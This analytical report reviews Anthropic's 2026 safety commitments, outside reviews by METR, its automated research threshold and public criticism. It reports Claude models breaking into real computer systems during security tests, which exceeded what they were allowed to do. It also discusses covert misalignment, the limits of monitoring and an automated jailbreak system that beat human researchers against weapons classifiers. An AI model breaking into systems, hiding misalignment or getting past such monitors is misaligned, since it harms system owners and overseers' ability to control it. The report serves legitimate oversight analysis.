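| Plan a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then met |
| Prototype for checking which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Keep Claude's training in line with its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
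| Find jailbreaks better than outside researchers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The last of these is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the outside researchers it pays through its bug bounty programme. Both tried to get answers to the same eight questions past three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

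In February, Anthropic was only moderately confident that it could meet this goal, so the goal was a meaningful one. However, the company assessed its own result and had not yet published a detailed account. The result is also slightly alarming because it shows that an automated attacker can find weaknesses in the classifiers much faster than people can. Anthropic is better placed to repair those weaknesses if it finds them before attackers do.

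The delay to the secure research environment was minor. Ten days before the original date, Anthropic announced that it had moved staff to more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more good. Its staff then built a prototype to measure how much extreme security would slow their work, but put little effort into the physical controls meant to accompany it. Karnofsky had complained that the old policy distracted people from routine security, and under the new one Anthropic could change course, as he intended.

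Anthropic had promised either to set a new goal for customer data within six weeks of the report or to announce that it would not. It announced that it would not, because it was already starting a major project and thought other internal deadlines would suffice. This kept the promise but left outsiders without a date by which to judge the project.

The goal on Claude's principles, which Anthropic publishes in a document called Claude's Constitution, has the poorest record. Anthropic kept the document up to date and tested its models against it, but admitted that it had challenged its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It stopped routinely checking samples of training data for conflicts with the Constitution because the checks had found nothing that other reviews missed. It retired the whole goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date, and had not yet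 decided what should replace it.

Dropping a check that finds nothing may be acceptable, but the Roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment, the area where outside reviewers soon afterward found Anthropic's evidence weakest. The company had promised to try not to lower a goal merely because it could not meet it. It gave other reasons for this change, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether those were the real reasons.

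### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and gave less reassurance about the risk from known types of weapons.

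That gap is in the one set of safeguards that Anthropic plans to maintain whatever its rivals do. It must have begun by September 2025, when version 2.2 still required those safeguards, so the firmer policy did not prevent it. Under the current policy, Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or report noteworthy departures from them, so a lapse that it discloses is not necessarily a breach.

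The disclosures changed the mind of at least one critic, Mowshowitz, who writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to have been sceptical of such reports. He found some of the new information alarming, but he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and would not have expected Anthropic to reveal all of them. His opinion of the company improved moderately, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst.

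Outside reviewers can partly test that assumption. METR (2026) reviewed the first Risk Report in May and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it did not think Anthropic had shown this. Anthropic had relied on a small internal survey about use of the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

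METR's October review covered a harder subject, whether Anthropic's models might secretly work against the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues on three grounds that they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way. First, Anthropic claims that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. Second, it claims that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Third, it claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop milder misalignment from causing a catastrophe, though it considers them only "somewhat likely" to stop one caused by severe hidden misalignment.

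Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public version of the report suggested.

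METR's reason for reassurance will not last. A model that is too limited to sabotage the company without being caught today may be followed by one that isn't, and the argument will then depend on the safeguards and training that METR trusted less. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Most of what METR said goes beyond its agreement with Anthropic about the risk.

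The terms of the review also limit what it can prove. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has since agreed to give independent evaluators much deeper access.

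One earlier episode shows why access matters, because preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to find an incident it would otherwise have overlooked, at least for a while. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth only after it began gathering transcripts to share with METR and noticed that its search had missed some.

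METR had more access for its November review of automated research, for which it saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. The public statement was true, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure well below the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

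Outside review has worked well as a check on Anthropic's candour and reasoning, but it is a poor replacement for a pause. METR twice found the company's evidence inadequate, and neither finding had any consequence under the policy. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to add safeguards if it could not show that a model was below a threshold. METR also agreed each time that the risk was low, so nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do if a reviewer said it was high.

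### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic reported on 10 November, in the documents for its share sale, that it had met the automated research threshold. Zinner compares this version with two earlier ones. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

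The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Unusually, it based the new finding on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. There is a good case for acting on expectations, since a company that waits for test results will learn about an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished.

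Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, describes this as activating part of the RSP. Reaching the threshold triggers the plans for security research, record-keeping, alignment checks and outside review that Anthropic had set out in version 3.0 and had mostly begun already, rather than the emergency brake that "activating" suggests. The plans also include attempts to fool the company's own alignment tests, and internal jailbreak testing that outperforms the bug bounty programme.

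Anthropic had finished only some of this when it made the announcement. The jailbreak testing was complete, but the records were due in January 2027 and the broader security improvements in July 2027. Anthropic had written in the Roadmap that AI might reach this level as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then. AI may not have reached the threshold early, since Anthropic was describing models it had yet to build, but the company had little time left to finish the preparations.

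Anthropic does not promise to adopt the stricter measures at this threshold on its own. These industry recommendations include controls that would stop even the chief executive from misusing the models.

Compulsory outside reviews, whose conclusions Anthropic cannot veto, and the promises to delay both depend on whether the company has a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold. Anthropic based its November finding on its expectations and pace of progress and did not name a model that had crossed the threshold, so it could argue that it has no highly capable model yet. Its own Responsible Scaling Officer would rule on the question.

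The promises to delay are looser on this point, because the one covering a clear lead also applies if Anthropic will "imminently" develop such a model. But Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either promise applies.

The critics had valued the old commitment because it would apply in this situation. The equivalent threshold in version 2.2 also covered progress that Anthropic expected, and it required protection against theft by states. Karnofsky had seen no plausible way to provide that in time without a pause or very restricted releases. The two thresholds are defined differently, so Anthropic might not have crossed both on the same day. But if it had kept the old policy, it would now probably face a choice between stopping and using the escape clause.

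Karnofsky had also predicted that staff would find it easier to report danger if doing so did not halt the company's work. The November finding fits his prediction, since Anthropic declared the threshold met without waiting to observe a doubling. But the share sale could also explain the finding, because a company selling shares can face serious legal trouble if it hides important risks from investors. Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which suggests that the share sale determined when and where the public learned of it.

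The finding may also have helped sell the shares. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's warning that such a filing is both disclosure and marketing. Techkoll reports that Max Tegmark, the physicist who had mocked the phrase "responsible scaling", accused Anthropic's leaders of warning in public about uncontrollable AI while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage. The claim about what Anthropic told investors is Tegmark's own. His organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published a statement condemning the company the day before its shares began trading.

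Zinner's criticism is narrower and harder to answer. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions also kept METR from publishing some of the forecasts. Outsiders know the company thinks it has met its most important threshold, but they lack the evidence to judge whether it is right.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

A few weeks before the November finding, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. He was prompted by a leaked draft bill in which Anthropic proposed replacing significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's nine criticisms and Amodei's reply.

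Two of the nine concern the company's policies. Calvin objected that in version 3.0 Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not provide assurance about the risk. He also objected to the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document on how Anthropic meets its legal duties. He called it a weaker alternative to the RSP, said Anthropic was the first company to create one, and complained that it contains no binding provisions on models used internally.

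The second objection is more serious than it sounds, because California can penalise a developer that breaks the framework it publishes under SB 53, whereas the RSP is voluntary. Anthropic says it keeps the two separate because it wants the RSP to focus on the most severe risks, which laws may define differently. But if Calvin is right about the compliance document, Anthropic has put its rules for internal models where regulators are least able to enforce them. This matters because the danger of automated research comes largely from what models do inside the company before release.

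Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary. Events since February partly support him. Anthropic had to rewrite the automated research threshold twice in four months, which would have been awkward if the threshold had been a legal obligation. This is a reason not to fix technical details in advance, but it does not explain why a company could not bind itself to something simpler, such as an independent review before it uses a much more capable model internally.

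Calvin also raised Anthropic's spending on chips and faster AI research, and its dealings with Congress. Amodei regarded the spending and research as ordinary business but accepted that the company could have handled its dealings with Congress better. Those dealings included a letter that blamed the break-ins during security tests on the faulty set-up and denied that they showed misaligned goals. Anthropic later retracted part of its position.

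Amodei then gave his own list of decisions from the past year that he said had made the world safer at a commercial cost. He thought they far outweighed Calvin's list. His list included supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, blocking a wide range of biology requests, delaying the release of Mythos, and publishing long safety reports. He also cited Anthropic's clash with the Department of War, its support for export controls, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

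The RSP required only two of these, the safeguards against biological weapons and the Risk Reports. It does not cover military contracts, export controls, sales to China, gifts of stock or which bills Anthropic should support. When Anthropic held back Mythos, it had not found that the threshold on which its promises to delay depend had been met. Most of the list is therefore evidence of Anthropic's judgement rather than of the policy's effect.

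The list is still substantial evidence. A company that cared only about money would have had little reason to do all these things, and Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot to do them. He adds that in several cases Anthropic was forced to act by other legitimate considerations, some of which the public cannot see. To that extent, the list overstates what the company would give up freely. It also does not answer Calvin's point about version 3.0. People who trust Amodei's judgement may be reassured by his past choices, but they still cannot tell from the policy when he would stop.

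### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November, Amodei announced another costly decision, to postpone the first stage of training for Anthropic's next major model by at least six weeks (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

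Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its existing models remained available.

These reasons closely resemble those in the abandoned commitment. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause training if its security fell behind its models, and now it was delaying training to improve its security. The delay is awkward both for critics who thought Anthropic would never slow down without a rule and for defenders who thought one company's pause would achieve little. However, six weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought it might take to meet the old security requirement. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word that training would otherwise have begun in November.

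The greatest difference is who decides when to resume. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic would have had to put specified security measures in place before resuming, whereas now it has to be satisfied with its own progress.

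In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei still calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He wants laws that require risk assessments and audits, place evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He presents Anthropic's own actions as first steps towards such laws and hopes to formalise them over time.

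The nearest thing to a lasting new commitment is his promise from earlier in the autumn to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with them. If they can see the forecasts and monitoring data that METR could not discuss or did not receive, they should be able to say much more about the next models. In the Roadmap, Anthropic also set itself deadlines of 15 December to propose how governments could support such evaluators, and 15 January to either propose ways of controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it will not.
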